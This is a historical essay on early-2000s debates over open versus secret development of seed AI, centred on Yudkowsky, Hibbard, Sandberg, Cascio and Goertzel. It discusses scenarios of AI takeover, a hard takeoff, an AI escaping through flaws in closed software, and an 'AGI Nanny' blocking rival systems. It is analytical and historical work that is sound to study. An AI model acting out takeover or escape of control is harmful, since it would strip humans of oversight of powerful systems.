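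He also saw forking as a protection against the institute itself. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is almost ready and the directors lose their nerve, or start demanding unworkable rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. If the code was public and the staff's contracts let them leave together, the engineers could threaten to "pack up our code and leave". He wrote that secrecy "usually serves nobody but the people holding the secret", and he wanted the institute to publish its accounts and even its salaries, and to let departing staff take its contact lists, so that the threat would be credible.

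This arrangement protected the engineers from the directors but gave the public no say over the engineers. Yudkowsky wanted the engineers to choose the AI's goals without a vote, even among Singularitarians. The arrangement still put some limit on what a few people at the top could do. When the institute closed its code, the engineers could no longer count on having a copy to take with them.

### A smaller team in place of an industry

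In a note at the head of the Plan, Yudkowsky wrote that much of the document had become obsolete since the institute was created in July 2000. He said that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute did not "currently plan to develop via an open-source method", and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He last edited the page in April 2001, but he was already defending the decision on 23 September 2000, so he had made it within three months of the founding.

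The note attributes the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He now thought a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had believed. If the problem turned out to be harder, the open-source plan would still be "a valid fallback".

In the Plan he had called a true mind too complex for any one project with realistic funding. Within a year he thought a private team might be enough, though he had no working program to support either estimate. In the summer of 2001, the Singularity Institute (2001) still described writing the AI's code as future work. Even if the new estimate was correct, it removed the main benefit of openness, the help of volunteers, without giving the team a reason to hide its code.

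### The economic argument of September 2000

Samantha Atkins, a software developer on the Extropians list, asked Yudkowsky by what right he would withhold technology that other people could use well, and why he thought his group could do without outside scrutiny. Yudkowsky replied that he had first turned away from open source because he started thinking about how people might misuse the intermediate stages of a seed AI. He then corrected himself: "Not 'misused', actually, so much as the miscellaneous economic fallout."

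He had worried about this before. In the Plan he had predicted that if AIs took over most programming, the result could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology, though he declined to list the possible disasters in public. He thought a sudden rise in productivity would cause mass unemployment in the economy of the day. At the time, he proposed promoting applications that would help people adapt, such as AI teachers, and not hurrying the disruptive ones.

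By September, his view of the benefits had changed. He told Samantha Atkins he was no longer sure that an AI industry would help much in building the seed AI. If it didn't, the institute would be disrupting the economy for little benefit. He added that if people had to live on Earth for another fifty years he would say "to heck with it, humanity will adjust", but that a seed AI could spare them the disruption altogether.

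The argument therefore depends on the Singularity coming soon. More than half of the fifty years have now passed. If the wait is long, the economy has to adapt to AI anyway, and the people who might have used the early tools go without them to no benefit. The argument also has little to do with source code. A closed program sold to every software firm in the world would put as many programmers out of work as a free one. To prevent the disruption, the institute had to keep its intermediate AIs off the market, whether or not it published their source code.

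Yudkowsky also complained, though he did not present this as a reason for the decision, that few people had shown they understood *Coding a Transhuman AI* and that he had yet to see anyone extend it to areas he had not covered. He said he dearly wished it were otherwise. After two years of publishing his theory without anyone building on it, he could reasonably expect little help with the code, although a program is easier to contribute to than a theory. A volunteer who can't improve the theory can still run the program and report what breaks.

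### The practical arguments of July 2001

The following July a subscriber who wrote under the name Reason asked why the institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where programmers worked together on open-source software. Reason also asked whether ten or twenty part-time volunteers could damage the mission in any way, which gave Yudkowsky an opening to discuss danger. Yudkowsky answered that he had once planned an open-source AI, but had learned from reading Raymond that the method suits only some kinds of project. He said it works best when people already understand what they are building, as the Linux programmers did because they were reproducing an older system, Unix. An open-source project is also hard to start without running code that does something interesting, and a general intelligence might need a great deal of code before it did anything at all. Finally, the method works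 best with a loosely distributed team, whereas an AI would probably need a very tightly knit one, especially at first.

Raymond's writing can't fully explain the decision, because Yudkowsky had already cited three of Raymond's essays in the Plan. Yudkowsky had also written there that volunteers would need something they could run, and had proposed that a few full-time developers build it before inviting anyone else. He had also known that Aicore was a new idea, and had concluded that it therefore needed a paid support staff. He had not previously seen either problem as a reason to close the project.

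Yudkowsky's view of the AI had changed more than his view of open source. In the Plan he had said that open source was possible only because Aicore was infrastructure, a common core to which different people could attach separate modules. By 2001 he no longer thought the work would divide so easily. When Reason suggested that programmers could split it up once they had a high-level design, Yudkowsky replied that coding a mind would take "deep understanding from everyone on the team", and that the problem would grow as they tried to solve it. If some piece did turn out to be separable, a part-time volunteer could write it as a member of the closed project.

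Other people on SL4 disagreed about the same point four years later. Michael Wilson, who had tried to design a general AI with collaborators, said that the work did not divide into modules and that the first success might come from "one mad genius" with a team of assistants. Corwin (2005), in *Fwd*, doubted that one person could design anything so complicated. He gave the example of Google. Its two founders had a simple idea but depended on other people's file system and computer clusters, which shaped the company in ways the founders had not planned. He still expected AI to need more central planning than most software. Both men were arguing about how hard AI would be to build, and neither mentioned what a stranger might do with the design.

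If Wilson and Yudkowsky were right about the work, they had a good case for a small team but not for secret code, because a project can decide separately who writes its program and who reads it. The small group behind SQLite, a widely used database program, publishes its code but rarely accepts contributions from outsiders, and the institute could have done the same. To justify keeping its code secret, the institute would have needed a reason beyond these practical arguments, such as commercial value or danger.

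The lack of running code was also a temporary obstacle. It would have justified keeping the project closed until it had a working prototype, and the institute could have reconsidered then.

### What happened to Flare

In the same message to Reason, Yudkowsky said that the institute might still open the development of tools. Four days later, in *PROJ*, Yudkowsky (2001) described Flare, a programming language, to possible volunteers as a future open-source project. He had no money for it and was looking for someone to lead it. He favoured a candidate in Atlanta, where he lived, because if they could meet in person he would have less to write down before handing the project over. The amount of explanation needed to hand over a programming language makes it easier to understand why he wanted the people building a mind to work closely together.

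The search was short, and on 24 July KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) named Dmitriy Myshkin as head of the project. In *Fwd*, the announcement in which he accepted the job, Myshkin hoped that Flare would speed up the institute's AI. The Singularity Institute adopted the licence of the programming language Python, with the names changed, and apparently did not use patentleft. It hoped to write the first line of code in late August. It thought Flare would probably not be ready when work on the AI began, in which case the programmers would have to imitate it in Python.

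Flare does not seem to have found many users. An anonymous contributor to the Tcl Wiki, a site for users of another programming language, joked that it "never got any love from anyone, and then it died", but an outsider's joke is weak evidence about why the project failed. Flare was supposed to be the easy part of the plan, which would win the volunteers and reputation that Aicore needed. If even Flare could not attract a community before it worked, Yudkowsky was probably right to expect the same trouble with an AI.

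The decision to publish Flare also suggests that his main worry was not helping rivals. He promoted the language as one that would let an AI examine and alter its own source code, the ability that defines a seed AI, and anyone building a rival could have used it. The institute had published *Creating Friendly AI* only a month earlier, so its theory and at least one of its tools were open while it planned to keep the AI's code closed. An institute worried mainly about rivals would have had reason to hesitate over publishing the theory and the tool as well as the code.

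### When publishing a design came to look dangerous

The economic reason was the only one Yudkowsky gave in 2000 and 2001 that concerned harm to other people, and that harm would have come from useful products. He did not argue that a careless group might use the institute's design to build an unsafe AI before anyone could build a safe one. He did not make this argument even in April 2001, when SL4 members were discussing an open-source seed AI and Adrian Tymes told him that to finish the system, he would have to publish notes detailed enough for someone else to build it.

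One reason for the omission may be that Yudkowsky still trusted competent builders, as he had in the Plan. In June 2002 Leitl told him that any seed AI that took off would turn into a "Blight", the name of a malevolent superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels. Yudkowsky denied that this was the default outcome for someone smart enough to build a seed AI with the computers of the time. If people able to build a seed AI were also able to make it safe, he would not need to fear most of those who could use a published design.

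A detailed enough design could still help people build an AI they could never have built alone, and Yudkowsky did not trust those people. He seems to have thought that nothing he posted would be detailed enough. In February 2002, Bradbury urged the Extropians to choose open-source software because an AI might break out through flaws in closed programs. Yudkowsky treated this as a question of computer security. He thought open source protected well against human attackers but might make little difference against an AI.

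Yudkowsky lost confidence in competent builders later that year. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled realising in late 2002 that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have killed everyone, as far as the proposal made sense at all, although he had meant well and had thought about the risks. He concluded that even the best of the available projects could be fatal, and that he should not proceed until he knew it was safe.

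The essay is about Yudkowsky's decision to stop building AI and does not discuss publication. But its conclusion matters for publication, because if a clever and well-intentioned person can build a machine that kills everyone, every extra person who learns how to build one adds to the danger. Yudkowsky may therefore plausibly have begun to see AI designs as dangerous to publish in late 2002. This is an inference from his views on building AI, and the 2005 exchange between Wilson and Corwin shows that people on SL4 could still argue for a closed team on grounds of difficulty alone.

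Members of LessWrong later argued directly that if the source code of a nearly finished AI were public, many groups could each decide whether it was safe enough to start, and the hastiest group would decide for everyone. Yudkowsky had said the open-source plan would be valid again if the institute's private team did not produce a seed AI. By then the team had not produced one, but the institute had moved towards safety research instead of reviving Aicore.

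The institute had not ruled out open AI code altogether, however. In 2008, eight years after Yudkowsky gave up the open-source plan, the institute and the company Novamente jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, according to Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who ran Novamente. He recalled this in a 2010 essay on the site of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. OpenCog was an open-source project to build a general AI, and it started from Novamente's software. The institute's leaders may have thought that OpenCog had little chance of producing a seed AI, in which case they had little to fear from its code.

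## The case against a closed team: errors, trust and power

Yudkowsky closed his project mostly because he had come to think that a small team, unlike a crowd of volunteers, could build a mind. His critics objected that a closed team would miss its own mistakes, alarm people who might otherwise accept its work, and have no right to settle something that would change everyone's life. A team could answer one of these objections without answering the others. For example, if it hired the best critics in the world and swore them to secrecy, it might find every error in its design but still have no authority to switch the machine on.

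### Finding the mistakes

Adrian Tymes urged Yudkowsky in April 2001 to publish his specifications, arguing in part that writing them out would expose gaps. A designer can believe that a plan in his head is complete until he tries to write notes that somebody else could build from. Tymes admitted that he had fooled himself in this way on projects he later abandoned. He had also posted a calculator for plasma engines to the Extropians, and saw its errors only afterward. As far as he knew, nobody else ever noticed them.

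The calculator example supports writing things down more than it supports publishing them. The outside readers Raymond called "many eyeballs" could have checked the work, but they apparently found nothing. The thought of an audience may have made Tymes look harder, but a closed team could get much of the same effect by having each member explain the design to the others. Tymes also hoped that one of the strangers then contacting the institute might be able to build the AI if Yudkowsky quickly handed over all the details, but he did not discuss what would happen if that person was careless.

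Reason, the subscriber who had asked about SourceForge that July, suggested a compromise. A tightly knit team would design a framework, specify how components should connect to it, then publish it widely and see who volunteered to write them. In every project Reason had encountered, at least 80 per cent of the programming time went on finishing things that had already been specified and prototyped, and Reason asked why an AI would be different. Yudkowsky replied that everyone coding a mind would need to understand it deeply, which amounted to denying that it had components people could write from a specification alone.

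Even if they did exist, Reason's plan would bring outsiders in rather late. The most dangerous mistakes in a seed AI would probably concern how it represents its goals, and the closed team would have settled that before anyone else saw the framework. Outsiders could still object, but by then the team would have a finished design to defend.

In *Open Source AI* (2008), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made a stronger case for outside readers. By then Yudkowsky wanted a design with a mathematical proof that the AI would stay friendly as it changed itself. The AI researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody could prove what an AI would achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky had answered that he only wanted to prove something about its intentions. Hibbard replied that a machine has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, so a guarantee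 about its intentions also requires a guarantee about the world.

If no proof was possible, Hibbard thought the next best thing was to have as many intelligent people as possible examine the design for flaws. If a proof was possible, outsiders would still be useful, because mathematicians often find errors in one another's published proofs. Somebody would also have to check that the design met the conditions in the proof. A reader can check a proof without seeing any code, but needs the code to check that the finished program matches it. The argument from error therefore applies to the code as well, whereas Tymes's reasons for publishing apply mainly to the design.

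Hibbard's own theory had by then received this kind of criticism. In a 2001 journal article he had proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected in a draft book chapter that a superintelligence with such values might cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard protested that no superintelligence would be fooled by those. In June 2006 Yudkowsky answered that it could tell a smiley face from a person and still class both as happiness, since nothing in its training would have taught it otherwise.

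Hibbard was not persuaded. He thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if its designers rewarded it for agreeing with them. He had already given up the hard-wired version of his idea, but he kept human happiness as the machine's basic value. Yudkowsky said he had chosen to criticize Hibbard, out of many researchers with similar ideas, because Hibbard had published his in a peer-reviewed journal. Publication had therefore brought Hibbard a serious critic without anyone releasing code, but it did not ensure that he would accept the criticism.

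### Winning over the undecided

In November 2002 the Extropians were discussing how Yudkowsky might find new support for his research post at the institute. On 8 November he wrote that he did not need to convince most of the field, only enough people to help him build a seed AI. He cared if somebody found "a genuine bug" in his theory, but if people ignored it for mistaken reasons, he thought that was their business. He had written one academic paper as clearly as he could, because he felt he owed something in return for all the science he had used, but he would not spend his life writing more.

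Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist in Stockholm, worried that Yudkowsky would work alone for decades and then read in the morning paper that somebody else had developed the same idea with funding and "lots of helpful smart postdocs". Yudkowsky said he did not mind if historians left him out, but he did mind if someone built an unfriendly AI first. Sandberg replied that their real disagreement was about difficulty, since Yudkowsky thought one sufficiently skilled group could build a seed AI, while Sandberg thought it was a messy problem that would benefit from the work of many groups.

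About two hours later Rafal Smigrodzki, another subscriber, suggested "extreme transparency". He argued that since the institute was not seeking patents or profits, it could show all its coding and testing live on the internet. It could also publish all its code, with weekly summaries for people who did not follow the technical details. He thought this would attract volunteers and keep people interested, although volunteers alone would not finish the job.

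Sandberg (2002) supported the idea for a different reason. He expected that if Yudkowsky convinced more people that a seed AI was workable, many of them would be frightened. Judging from genetics and other fields, he thought people tend to accept a technology when its developers work openly from an early stage. He believed nothing would reassure those who thought the whole project sinister, but that the people in the middle mattered most. Yudkowsky does not seem to have answered. His remarks about academia were not a reply to Smigrodzki's proposal, since he made them about five hours before it.

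Smigrodzki's policy would have opened the project's aims, theory, code and progress all at once. Sandberg's reason supports opening the aims and progress, because worried outsiders want to know about them. Few undecided people would read source code, and the weekly summaries would probably help them more.

Other people drew the same lesson from genetics. Hibbard, in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a page that lists his writings, quotes a 2008 account of a talk by the geneticist Craig Venter. Venter gave about 150 talks a year to avoid repeating the trouble over genetically modified crops, where there had been too little transparency. But the European Union later made producers label food containing those crops, and most European supermarkets stopped stocking it. People who can see what a developer is doing may decide that they don't want it, which is a good result for them but not the one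 Sandberg was offering Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky's 2000 strategy had relied on most of the public not paying attention, and a project does not need public trust while nobody is watching it. Once people start watching, a secretive team has to ask for their trust just when it looks most suspicious, without the record that a team could point to after years of working openly.

In 1989 Hibbard released Vis5D, which he described as the first open-source system for displaying data in three dimensions. None of his fears about making it open source came true, and the users' generosity kept surprising him. Meanwhile, a proprietary system in his department had led to mistrust and technical problems. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal. People also have much less reason to fight over visualization software than they would over a superintelligence.

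### By what right

Samantha Atkins asked about secrecy within weeks of the institute's founding. On 16 September 2000, Yudkowsky claimed that he could, if he had to, write complete instructions on the spot for the "Sysop", his name for a superintelligence that would run the world's affairs much as an operating system runs a computer. He would have to take some dangerous shortcuts, mostly by relying for a while on trustworthy humans. Atkins said she looked forward to seeing the instructions, and asked whether he meant to show them only to his team, and if so, why.

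By 29 September she had Yudkowsky's answer about economic disruption and found it unconvincing. She wrote that businesses were already using AI in ways that would cause the disruption anyway, and that the institute's discoveries would add little. She asked whether he thought himself qualified "to decide for all of us" which technologies people could have, and invited him to present his credentials. She also asked whether his colleagues had any say, or had to let him decide as a condition of joining. When he complained that few people understood his theory, she pointed out that a person could understand it and still disagree.

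Yudkowsky did not claim any special right. In the quarrel with Leitl on the same day, he wrote that he could do only two things about who built the first AI: write down what he knew about making one friendly, and try to be first. This is a reason for him to join the race, but anyone else who thought their own intentions were good would have the same reason.

Yudkowsky had a better answer by June 2002. Leitl had told him that any seed AI he made would be "most assuredly yours", and Yudkowsky replied that preventing this was part of the problem he had to solve. He said that a person could help create an AI without making it reflect them personally, and that the result might be exactly the same as if another competent group had done the work.

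If he could manage that, it would matter much less who was on the team. But Atkins was also asking who would decide whether to run the machine, and who could use the technology the project produced along the way. A fair outcome does not settle either question. People outside the team would also have to take the team's word that the machine was impartial, so this answer gives them more reason to want to see the design.

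### Hibbard against the institute

The argument became openly political in May 2003, when *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) criticized the institute's view of regulation. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be unworkable, and argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to make AI friendly. Hibbard thought history gave people reason not to trust the good intentions of individuals. In any case, he expected the researchers' employers to choose the AI's values. Companies would choose profit and governments would choose military power, unless a public movement forced them to do otherwise.

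Yudkowsky answered the next day that "there is nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it values that represented humanity fairly. He found it hard to believe that a person who had mastered such a difficult skill would use it for something "small and mean". People who had not mastered it might still destroy the world by accident if they had enough computing power to produce an AI they did not understand. He also doubted that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe. He said he could not write guidelines that would protect a project unless its researchers already understood enough to have written the same ones.

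Hibbard pointed out that officials already regulated nuclear power stations. He argued that an AI built for profit could enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and that one built for military victory could kill a great many people. He also thought that powerful organisations would soon learn the essential algorithms, since nobody had kept important ones secret for long.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on a link between skill and decency. The engineers who built the V-2 rocket for Nazi Germany were very skilled and still used slave labour. Yudkowsky could reply that building a Friendly AI, unlike building a rocket, requires an understanding of morality, but a person can understand morality well and still behave badly. His point about accidents is more convincing. It also makes outside criticism more valuable, since a well-meaning team has no other protection against a mistake that all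 its members share.

Hibbard complained on his website of the institute's "contempt for the democratic process", which reminded him of the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. One of his two examples was a message by Samantha Atkins, who evidently objected to a closed team without putting much faith in voters.

Hibbard also asked how a small group meant to impose its safe design on everyone else. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) inferred that the institute planned to finish first, but he found it hard to imagine it beating competitors that included Google, IBM and the US Department of Defense. Even if it did, he wrote, the government would take over. His precedent was George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and then faced prison if he publicised his work. Hibbard did not mention that the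 government withdrew its secrecy order within months, after the university protested and newspapers took an interest, so the case also suggests that publicity can protect a small project.

The following May, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) bluntly asked Yudkowsky, who was speaking at a Stanford conference on the Singularity, whether the institute intended to build AI first and "take over the world before governments have time to react" and, if not, who would enforce its design. The *Plan to Singularity* had described something close to such a takeover in 2000, with a hidden superintelligence. Hibbard was still asking these questions in his 2008 paper.

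### The builders as humanity's agents

*Open Source AI* contains the most careful version of Hibbard's political case. He argued that because people specialise, they have to let experts act for them, as citizens do with officials and shareholders do with managers. Any such agent may serve himself at the expense of the people he represents, which Hibbard called corruption. He saw transparency as the essential tool for preventing it, because it lets those people see the agent's decisions and circumstances.

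Hibbard then applied this to AI. He argued that superhuman AI will require extreme expertise and large resources, so its designers and the powerful leaders who control the money will make the decisions. Those decisions will affect humanity more profoundly than any earlier technology. The designers and leaders therefore represent everyone's interests "whether they like it or not". The law does not recognise this, so they may feel no duty to anybody, and even those who do will face intense temptation because the stakes are high. Hibbard concluded that law and public opinion must come to treat them as humanity's agents, and that keeping them honest will require transparency, "which includes an open source design for AI".

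The doubtful step in Hibbard's argument is from affecting people to representing them. A factory that pollutes a river affects everybody downstream, but its owner is not their agent, because they never appointed him and he never agreed to act for them. Hibbard did not need this step. The people downstream have a claim to know what goes into the river simply because it can poison them, and the public has the same kind of claim on anyone who builds a machine that could harm people.

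Hibbard conceded that open code might help malicious or incompetent people build harmful AIs. He wanted benign and competent people to outcompete them, and the good AIs to restrain the bad ones. He expected this to work because AI would probably appear first in a democracy, and because democratic governments control more technology than any other institution. But if everybody has the design, the benign builders lose one of their advantages and must rely mainly on having more computers.

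He later argued that this would be enough. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) predicted that the first human-level AIs would need more computing power than all but a few institutions possess, so governments could detect and stop a secret one. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) added that algorithms alone would be little help to "bad guys", who would also need data about the world and would reveal themselves by collecting it. Both arguments get weaker as computers become cheaper and data easier to copy.

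Hibbard replied to those who feared a hard takeoff that progress would be gradual up to the human level. People would first get used to talking machines and household robots, and would start to debate what was coming. The first human-level machines might then spend years or decades learning from experience. His answer about malicious builders depends on this gradual progress, because good AIs cannot restrain a bad one that has already surpassed them.

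He also accepted that humanity had arguably benefited from secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons, but he thought AI was different. Weapons are useful only for harming people, and an elite that used them would damage its own economy and lose its legitimacy, so it has a reason to hold back. Using AI selfishly would make an elite more powerful without any loss to itself, and it could use the AI to prevent anyone else from building one.

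This is a good reason to fear a government or company with a secret AI, but it does little to support publishing the design. Secrecy about how to build nuclear weapons also keeps them from people who have no economy or legitimacy to lose. If the first AI can prevent all others, who finishes first matters a great deal, and publishing the design improves the chances of whoever takes the fewest precautions.

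### Inspection or publication

On 26 May 2003 Hibbard had proposed that designers should have to satisfy government regulators that their machines were safe, a weaker demand than open code. He answered the complaint that officials were too stupid to understand the designs by pointing out that the government had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project. He argued that developers who refused to cooperate would have to hide their computers and staff, which would slow them down. He also thought whistle-blowers would soon expose a secret project in a country like the United States, and found it "hard to imagine a safe singularity created in secret". A team could meet all of these demands by letting inspectors in, without releasing anything to the public.

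The difference came up again in March 2016, when Hibbard, Baladis and colleagues launched *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a petition for AI to be developed and used as openly as possible, so that it would be something "the whole human race is doing for itself". Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, replied within days on the petition's discussion page, *Getting the word out about the petition*. She thought it was very important for people to know what AI is used for and how it works, but dangerous to open-source advanced AI, because laypeople might do harm with buggy code and bad actors might take code that lacked safeguards. She wished the petition had separated the two demands.

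In his reply, Hibbard cited Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that cheated on emissions tests. He argued that because the code was a trade secret, the company could claim the software did one thing when it did another. He also discussed *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that imagined a "Dr. Good" who might build AI safely if "Dr. Evil" did not get the code. Hibbard asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good.

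Researchers in West Virginia helped expose Volkswagen without seeing its code, by driving the cars on ordinary roads and measuring the exhaust. Regulators with a right to read the software might have caught the company years earlier without publishing it. Publication would not have been enough, since a dishonest company can publish one program and install another. Much of what a learning AI does depends on its training, so even an honest copy of its code may reveal little. Somebody has to examine the machine itself, whether or not the code is published.

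The best argument for publishing the code, rather than only having it inspected, is that inspectors may also act in their own interests. Hibbard warned that AI is so complex that companies could easily capture the officials who regulate them, and he looked to an informed public to prevent this. Most people would need experts to read the code for them, but if it is open they can choose those experts themselves. A government could get some of this benefit by admitting several inspectors from rival organisations, including some that the developer dislikes, and forbidding them to take copies. This would protect the public better than publication if a reader of the code was malicious, but less well if all the inspectors were corrupt.

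Hibbard's argument about agents therefore supports outside inspection, but it supports open code only where people cannot trust the inspectors. Samantha Atkins had asked for more than inspection, because she wanted other people to be able to use the technology.

### Openness as a defence

Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had debated Joy in April 2000, argued that sharing the technology would make people safer. In *Open the Future*, Cascio (2004) agreed with Yudkowsky that attempts to suppress powerful technologies drive them underground, but he did not conclude that a trustworthy team should develop them first. He distrusted all secretive organisations, citing as examples the US National Security Agency, the agricultural company Monsanto and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway.

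Joy had warned that knowledge alone might be enough to misuse the new technologies. Cascio replied that knowledge would also enable the defences. He accepted that terrorists and dictators would use openly published information, but said that they already obtained dangerous technologies despite existing restrictions. Openness, he argued, would add millions of people who understood the danger and wanted to help. He compared this to computer viruses. If everyone can read a program's source code, a few people may write new viruses, but many others can find and repair the flaws.

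His most detailed example concerned germ warfare. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that its air-quality monitors would also look for some of the germs that terrorists might release. Analysing the samples took so much computing that it limited the number of monitors and the variety of germs they could detect. Cascio proposed sending the data to millions of home computers for analysis, as protein-folding researchers already did with volunteers' computers. Any biologist with time to spare could then download the results and start developing a countermeasure.

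The example shows how volunteers can help once somebody has detected an attack, but it is less useful for deciding whether to publish the means of attack. A programmer can write and distribute a patch in days, whereas a vaccine usually takes much longer to test and manufacture. An AI in a hard takeoff might leave no time for either. Cascio's claim that determined people will get the technology anyway is also much stronger for something that many laboratories can already make than for a design that only one team has.

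Cascio ended by appealing to democracy, writing that the best way to reach decisions that serve everyone "is to let us all decide". But open code lets each person with a computer decide alone, so if nine groups judge an AI too dangerous to run, the tenth can still run it. A vote could stop the tenth group only if somebody could enforce the result, and enforcement is easier when fewer people have the code. Cascio's more modest proposals avoid this problem. He wanted governments to lift restrictions on academic discussion, use open-source software for purposes such as voting, and put publicly funded research in the public domain.

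### OpenCog

Ben Goertzel defended open AI code while writing it. In 2008, when he was the institute's director of research, the institute helped fund his OpenCog project, but it later came to prefer closed development. In a 2010 blog post, he rejected the institute's view that an advanced AI without proven friendliness would probably destroy humanity. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, then described how an open project might make friendly AI more likely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can.

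Goertzel and Pitt doubted that anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI. They distrusted self-appointed elites deciding what was best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They argued that a closed group offers less protection than it appears to, because outsiders may seize its work by force, or a member may defect after a quarrel or for personal gain. They also thought a closed project could not get criticism as good as programmers give public code.

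They admitted that terrorists might copy an open project and make something terrible. They observed that much dangerous knowledge was already public and that terrorist groups made little use of it, apparently because few of their members had the skill to turn it into working technology. But they could not say how far this lack of skill would protect against misuse. Open-source projects try to provide software that people can run without being able to write it, so a successful OpenCog would reduce the skill a terrorist needed.

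Several of their nine proposals depended on having enough time. They wanted an AGI's first improvements to itself to come slowly, with people closely involved. They hoped that a community of AGIs with similar ethics might restrain a member that went wrong, but conceded that it might be powerless against one in a hard takeoff. They also recommended developing AGI soon, because the same ideas would produce faster progress on the better computers available in ten or twenty years, leaving less time to work out the ethics.

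One of their scenarios shows how little control an open project has over its results. They imagined an "AGI Nanny", a machine of at least human intelligence that would watch over the world and block more advanced AI until people understood it better. The team building the Nanny might end up racing another team that was trying to build a self-improving AI. They wrote that both teams might be using copies of the same code, possibly OpenCog's.

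Goertzel returned to the question in *Transparent AGI* (2016), after the transparency petition drew similar objections. He accepted that any particular AGI might be safer in the hands of a well-chosen group, but thought his critics had forgotten that openness also affects what kind of AGI gets built. He suspected that a large and varied community would produce a more robust machine, and that a company's commercial goals would blind its staff to some of the risks. An altruistic group could also copy the public code and improve it according to its own ideas. A malicious group could do the same, and Goertzel accepted that a "nasty group" seemed more likely to get hold of an AGI if its developers worked in the open. But he suspected that closed development made things more likely to go wrong in the hands of well-meaning groups, especially those with narrow commercial or military goals.

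He suggested that somebody should draw up a decision tree, and a simple one shows why the dispute was so hard to settle. Suppose a closed team has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by accident, and openness halves this to 15 per cent but adds a separate 20 per cent chance that somebody misuses the code. The open project then has a 68 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) of avoiding both, so its risk is 32 per cent, slightly higher than the closed team's. If the chance of misuse is only 10 per cent, the open project's risk falls to about 24 per cent and it is safer. Nobody in the debate had a way to measure any of these probabilities. Goertzel said that he had no "knockout argument" for openness and denied that his opponents had one for secrecy.

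Goertzel thought the answer might depend on how AGI would be built. If a fairly simple design would give dramatically better results to anyone who "knows the trick", he saw a reasonable case for keeping it secret, provided people could trust the group that had it. But if AGI would come from combining many components over years of work, he thought a large community could contribute more, and employees who changed jobs would spread the secrets anyway. Sandberg had told Yudkowsky much the same thing in 2002. The member who shared Goertzel and Pitt's paper in a LessWrong discussion thought their approach might work if AI improved gradually, but would probably fail in a hard takeoff or if the world already had far more computing power than the first AGI needed.

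## How beliefs about takeoff decide between silence and publicity

Anders Sandberg had already worked out how the choice between secrecy and openness might depend on how AI would be built. He did so on the Extropians list in August 2003, after a hobbyist tried to start an AI by giving the code away. The hobbyist's weblog, later headed *Perl for Modular AI* (2007), invited all Perl programmers to write the main loop of a simple AI and put it on the web for others to extend, in the hope that many versions would spread and the fittest would survive. Someone on the list asked whether this was safe or prudent.

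The version that the hobbyist posted on 13 August was safe. It ran through six modules in turn, but five of them, including "think", were empty, and the sixth asked the user to press a key. The question of safety would matter a great deal, though, if somebody posted code that worked.

### Sandberg's eight cases

Sandberg (2003) replied in *Is this safe/prudent ?* by considering the combinations of answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether an AI can rapidly improve itself, which he called "autodevelopment"; whether a project must pass a high threshold of complexity before that begins, rather than just find the right seed; and whether the effect on the world is large.

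| Case | Rapid self-improvement | High threshold | Effect | What the case would be like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Small | AI improves step by step and never becomes very clever |
| 2 | No | No | Large | A broad research effort can reach superintelligence |
| 3 | No | Yes | Small | Progress needs a huge push that is hard to justify |
| 4 | No | Yes | Large | Progress needs a huge push, with a large result |
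| 5 | Yes | No | Small | Small groups can build a seed AI, and officials are not worried |
| 6 | Yes | No | Large | Small groups can build a seed AI, and officials want to stop them |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Small | Only a huge project could succeed, and few people would fund one |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Large | Only a huge project could succeed, and governments want to control it |

Sandberg set aside the first four cases, although he thought refined versions of them were real possibilities. Partway through the message, he also changed the meaning of the third question. He had been asking how powerful AI would be, but decided that policy would depend on how powerful people *thought* it would be.

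A persuasive advocate can change how powerful other people expect AI to be, but not whether AI can improve itself. Publicity can therefore turn the scheme's case 5 into case 6, or case 7 into case 8.

### What a believer should do

In 2003 Sandberg thought that officials and the public either had not heard of seed AI or considered it unlikely, so its believers were free to work. He predicted that this would end if policymakers came to think, as he understood Yudkowsky to believe, that a seed AI was possible, powerful and fairly easy to build. In that case he expected "marines kicking in doors," because after the attacks of September 2001 policymakers would treat AI research like work on home-made biological weapons.

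A person who believed that the threshold for takeoff was low should therefore try to convince the world of this only if raids on AI developers seemed a good idea. Someone who expected to get the AI right, or who was a megalomaniac, would do better to work in secret and hope to finish first. Publishing the code made sense for people who thought that almost any AI would be safe or would disrupt the world only slightly, because other programmers could then speed up the work.

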